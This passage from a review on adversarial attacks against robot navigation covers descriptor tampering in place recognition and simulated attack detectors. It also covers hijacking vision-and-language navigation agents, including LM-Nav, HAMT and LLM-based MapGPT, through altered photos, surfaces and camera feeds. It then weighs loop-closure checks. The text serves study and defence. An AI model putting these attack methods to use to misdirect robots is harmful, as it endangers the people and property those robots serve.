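The term $\lVert n\rVert^2$ is the same for every stored image. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so the last term is close to 0. All the distances therefore increase by about the same amount, and the closest image usually stays the closest.

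Values copied from a wrong image instead bring the descriptor closer to that particular wrong place. Suppose the current descriptor matches the correct stored image almost exactly, and the attacker replaces a share $f$ of its numbers with those of a wrong image. If $D$ is the distance between the two stored images, the altered descriptor's squared distance is about $fD^2$ from the correct image and about $(1-f)D^2$ from the wrong one. The wrong image becomes the closer match once $f$ exceeds one half. In Malone and colleagues' tests, which mixed all the attack types, errors rose sharply when the altered share went from 40% to 50%.

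Attacks with copied values did more damage in an office than on an outdoor campus, probably because the office's corridors already looked alike. These attacks also require more access than putting up a poster, because the attacker must read the stored descriptors and alter the robot's data while it runs.

In a separate test, the researchers altered the images themselves. They used the internal workings of one network, MixVPR, to calculate subtle changes to 3,876 street images, then showed the results to four networks:

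| Network | Correct to within 3 m, original images | Correct to within 3 m, altered images |
|---|---|---|
| MixVPR | 86.2% | 24.5% |
| AP-GeM | 71.1% | 60.2% |
| NetVLAD | 68.0% | 45.6% |
| SALAD | 84.8% | 67.9% |

The attack did much less damage to networks it was not designed for. It also used the true location of every image, which a real attacker might not know precisely.

### A detector inside the navigation loop

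Malone and colleagues judged an attack detector by its effect on navigation, rather than by the usual counts of attacks caught and false alarms raised. They simulated a robot travelling through a hostile area divided into zones. In each zone, one of two speeds was safer, but the robot didn't know which one, or where the zones began. An attacker altered 10% of the camera readings at the safer speed and 70% at the other. Speed stands for any choice that affects exposure to attack, such as which sensor or route to use.

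The robot responded to the detector in three ways:

1. When the detector flagged a reading, the robot could reject the position calculated from it.
2. After ten alarms, it tried each speed for ten images and counted the alarms.
3. It continued at the speed with fewer alarms.

The detectors were simulated too. Each flagged a fixed share of attacked readings and a fixed share of clean ones at random. The researchers ran 100 random arrangements of zones on recordings from the office and the campus, altering between 10% and 50% of the descriptor in each attack. Along-track error is the distance between the calculated and true positions, measured along the route. The table gives its mean in metres, with each detector described by its true positive rate and its false positive rate:

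| Place and network | No detector | 50% / 50% | 60% / 40% | 75% / 25% | 95% / 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, AP-GeM | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Office, NetVLAD | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Office, SALAD | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Campus, AP-GeM | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Campus, NetVLAD | 1.44 | 1.41 | 1.01 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Campus, SALAD | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

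A detector that caught 60% of attacks and wrongly flagged 40% of clean readings reduced the mean error by 20% to 30%. When it caught 75% and wrongly flagged 25%, the reduction was 42% to 60%. Better detectors reduced the error further, but each improvement added less.

The median error barely changed, because most positions were accurate to within 20 centimetres even without a detector. The detector made large errors less frequent, but the largest, about 35 metres in the office and 80 metres on the campus, stayed almost the same.

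Malone and colleagues also recorded the share of readings attacked, the time spent at the unsafe speed and the longest run of attacks. All three fell as detection improved. Finally, they counted the robot as lost if the attacker altered more than a set share of its readings. With a limit of 50%, the robot completed 75% to 95% of its trips without a detector and all of them with any detector. With a limit of 33%, it completed 10% to 20% without a detector, but typically all of them if the detector's true positive rate was above 60%.

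These completion rates depend heavily on the limit. Without a detector, the robot kept to one speed, which was the safer one in about half the zones, so the attacker altered about 40% of its readings on average. That average is just under the 50% limit and just over the 33% limit. The detector that did no better than chance also met the 50% limit on every trip, probably because its false alarms made the robot change speed often, which kept it from spending long at the wrong speed.

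### Why a detector with many false alarms can help

A detector with a 25% false positive rate can still be useful because the robot does not choose its speed from a single alarm. In ten readings at each speed, the 75% / 25% detector raises an average of three alarms at the safer speed and six at the unsafe speed. If both trials are in the same zone, the safer speed produces fewer alarms about 88% of the time and the same number about 7% of the time.

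Rejecting a good position also does little harm if the robot has another way to track its movement. Suppose it gets a visual position every metre and its wheel sensors drift by 2 centimetres per metre. One false alarm then adds about 2 centimetres of error until the next visual position, and five in a row would add about 10 centimetres. The chance that the next five clean readings all cause false alarms is only 0.1%. Accepting one false position could cause an error of 30 metres. Without wheel sensors or another substitute, the same detector would leave the robot with no position for a quarter of its clean readings. Malone and colleagues do not say what their simulated robot would use instead.

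Their result also depends on frequent attacks. In a safe area, a 25% false positive rate would produce about ten false alarms in every 40 images, so the robot would keep testing its speeds for no reason. The simulated detectors made each mistake independently, but a real detector that misses a poster in one frame will probably miss it in the next, so ten readings would provide much less information than in the calculation above.

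Building a map requires a stricter detector than following a route, because a single false loop closure can distort the whole map, while a robot on a known route can correct a false position at the next accurate one. If an attacker tried four times to cause a false loop closure, a detector that caught 75% of attempts would miss one on average.

### Robots that follow directions

In vision-and-language navigation, a robot follows spoken or written directions such as "go past the white truck and stop at the stop sign". It must match the words to its camera view or to images stored in its map, so an attacker can misdirect it by changing either.

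In *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems*, Islam, Salman and colleagues (2024) attacked LM-Nav by altering its stored photographs. LM-Nav uses a language model to extract landmarks from the directions and an image-and-text model called CLIP to find them in a map made of photographs. The researchers changed some photographs too slightly for a person to notice, but CLIP then matched them to the wrong landmarks. The system planned a route past these false landmarks to a destination that the attacker had chosen.

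The attack changed all 20 planned routes. In a large environment, nine out of ten new routes ended at the attacker's destination, but in a small one only three out of ten did. LM-Nav adds up the match scores for all the landmarks, and an earlier landmark with a high score sometimes drew the route back to it. All the tests used recorded environments.

Islam and colleagues detected altered photographs by adding a tiny amount of random noise to each image. The noise changed CLIP's descriptors of altered images much more than those of originals, which let them distinguish the two with 96% accuracy. However, they chose the noise level in the same environment where they measured the accuracy, and they warn that the best level may differ elsewhere. For stored images, a cryptographic checksum recorded when the robot takes each photograph is a simpler check. It would reveal any later change, much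 as a signature does for a satellite image.

A checksum cannot protect against changes to the surroundings themselves. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, altered the surfaces of furniture in simulated homes. They had full access to the navigation model, called HAMT, and optimised each surface to make it either stop or follow a chosen path. The table shows the results for directions that they had not used when designing the surfaces, on a dataset of short routes and one of longer routes:

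| Outcome | Short routes, normal | Short routes, altered | Long routes, normal | Long routes, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the altered object | 1% | 76% | 14% | 25% |
| Ends at the attacker's destination | 4% | 22% | 6% | 20% |
| Ends at the user's destination | 82% | 54% | 59% | 26% |

The last two rows come from the attack that tried to redirect the robot. Stopping the robot was much easier than leading it somewhere, at least on short routes. Yang and colleagues suggest that stopping worked less well on long routes because the model had learned to associate those routes with more steps. They did not test real furniture.

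Newer attacks need less access to the navigation model. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025) describes a black-box attack that changes indoor lighting. *AdvNav* (2026) describes another, which alters the robot's camera images throughout a trip and uses only the robot's behaviour to improve the changes. Its success rate was 50% against HAMT. Against MapGPT, a navigation system built on a large language model, it was 66% with Qwen3-VL and 87% with GPT-4V.

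Replacing HAMT with a system built on a more general model therefore gave no protection in these tests. Qwen3-VL did better than GPT-4V, a 2023 model, but two models are too few to show that newer ones are becoming harder to mislead. Altering the camera images requires access to the robot's video feed, so the results do not show whether a poster or a lamp in the robot's surroundings could mislead it.

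### Checks on loop closures and the true matches they lose

Any check strict enough to stop false loop closures will also reject some true ones, which leaves ordinary drift in the map. None of the SLAM and place-recognition studies described here measures how many true matches these checks would reject, so the estimates below come from simple calculations.

A geometric check tests whether the matching points in two images fit a single movement of the camera. It rejects scenes that look alike overall but differ in detail. A printed pattern defeats it more easily, because two copies of the same pattern also match in detail. Requiring more matching points makes an attack harder, but true matches have fewer of them when the light or viewing angle has changed. Suppose that out of 100 true returns to a place, 60 produce more than 50 matching points, 30 produce between 30 and 50, and 10 produce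 fewer than 30, while a planted pattern produces 40. A minimum of 30 points accepts the planted pattern and loses 10 true matches, and raising the minimum to 50 rejects the pattern but loses 40 true matches. Requiring the points to be spread across the whole image might work better against a single printed board, but would lose true matches when a parked van covers half the view.

The robot can also check a proposed loop closure against its wheel and motion sensors. The outlier test used in Kalman filters, with a limit of 3.841, rejects 5% of true matches if the robot estimates its drift correctly. If the actual drift is twice the estimate, the test rejects about a third of true matches, and these are the ones that would have corrected the most drift.

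This check is strongest soon after the system has established a reliable position. If drift is typically 1% of the distance travelled, the test allows a mismatch of about 0.8 metres after 40 metres and would easily reject the false match in the corridor example. After 2 km, it allows about 39 metres, so a false match between two neighbouring doors could pass. Xu and colleagues recommend combining cameras with other sensors but did not test this against their attacks.

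Delayed acceptance means waiting for several consistent matches before closing the loop. If the software recognises a true return in 90% of frames, independently of the other frames, a rule that requires three matches in a row fails on the first three frames 27% of the time, and a rule that requires five fails on the first five 41% of the time. A robot that drives back along a whole street will get many more chances to match, but one that only crosses its old path at a junction may not.

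The robot should accept a match only if the surroundings still match once it has travelled far enough that the board is out of sight. Waiting for more frames does not help if the board stays in view for all of them. With a distance requirement, the robot would lose every true match on stretches shorter than that distance.

A robot could also close the loop provisionally and keep its original measurements. If later images contradict the match, it can remove the link and recalculate the map. In the corridor example, this would restore the 10-metre spacing exactly. The robot would lose fewer true matches than with a long delay, but it would need more storage. It also should not share the map with other robots until it has confirmed the link.
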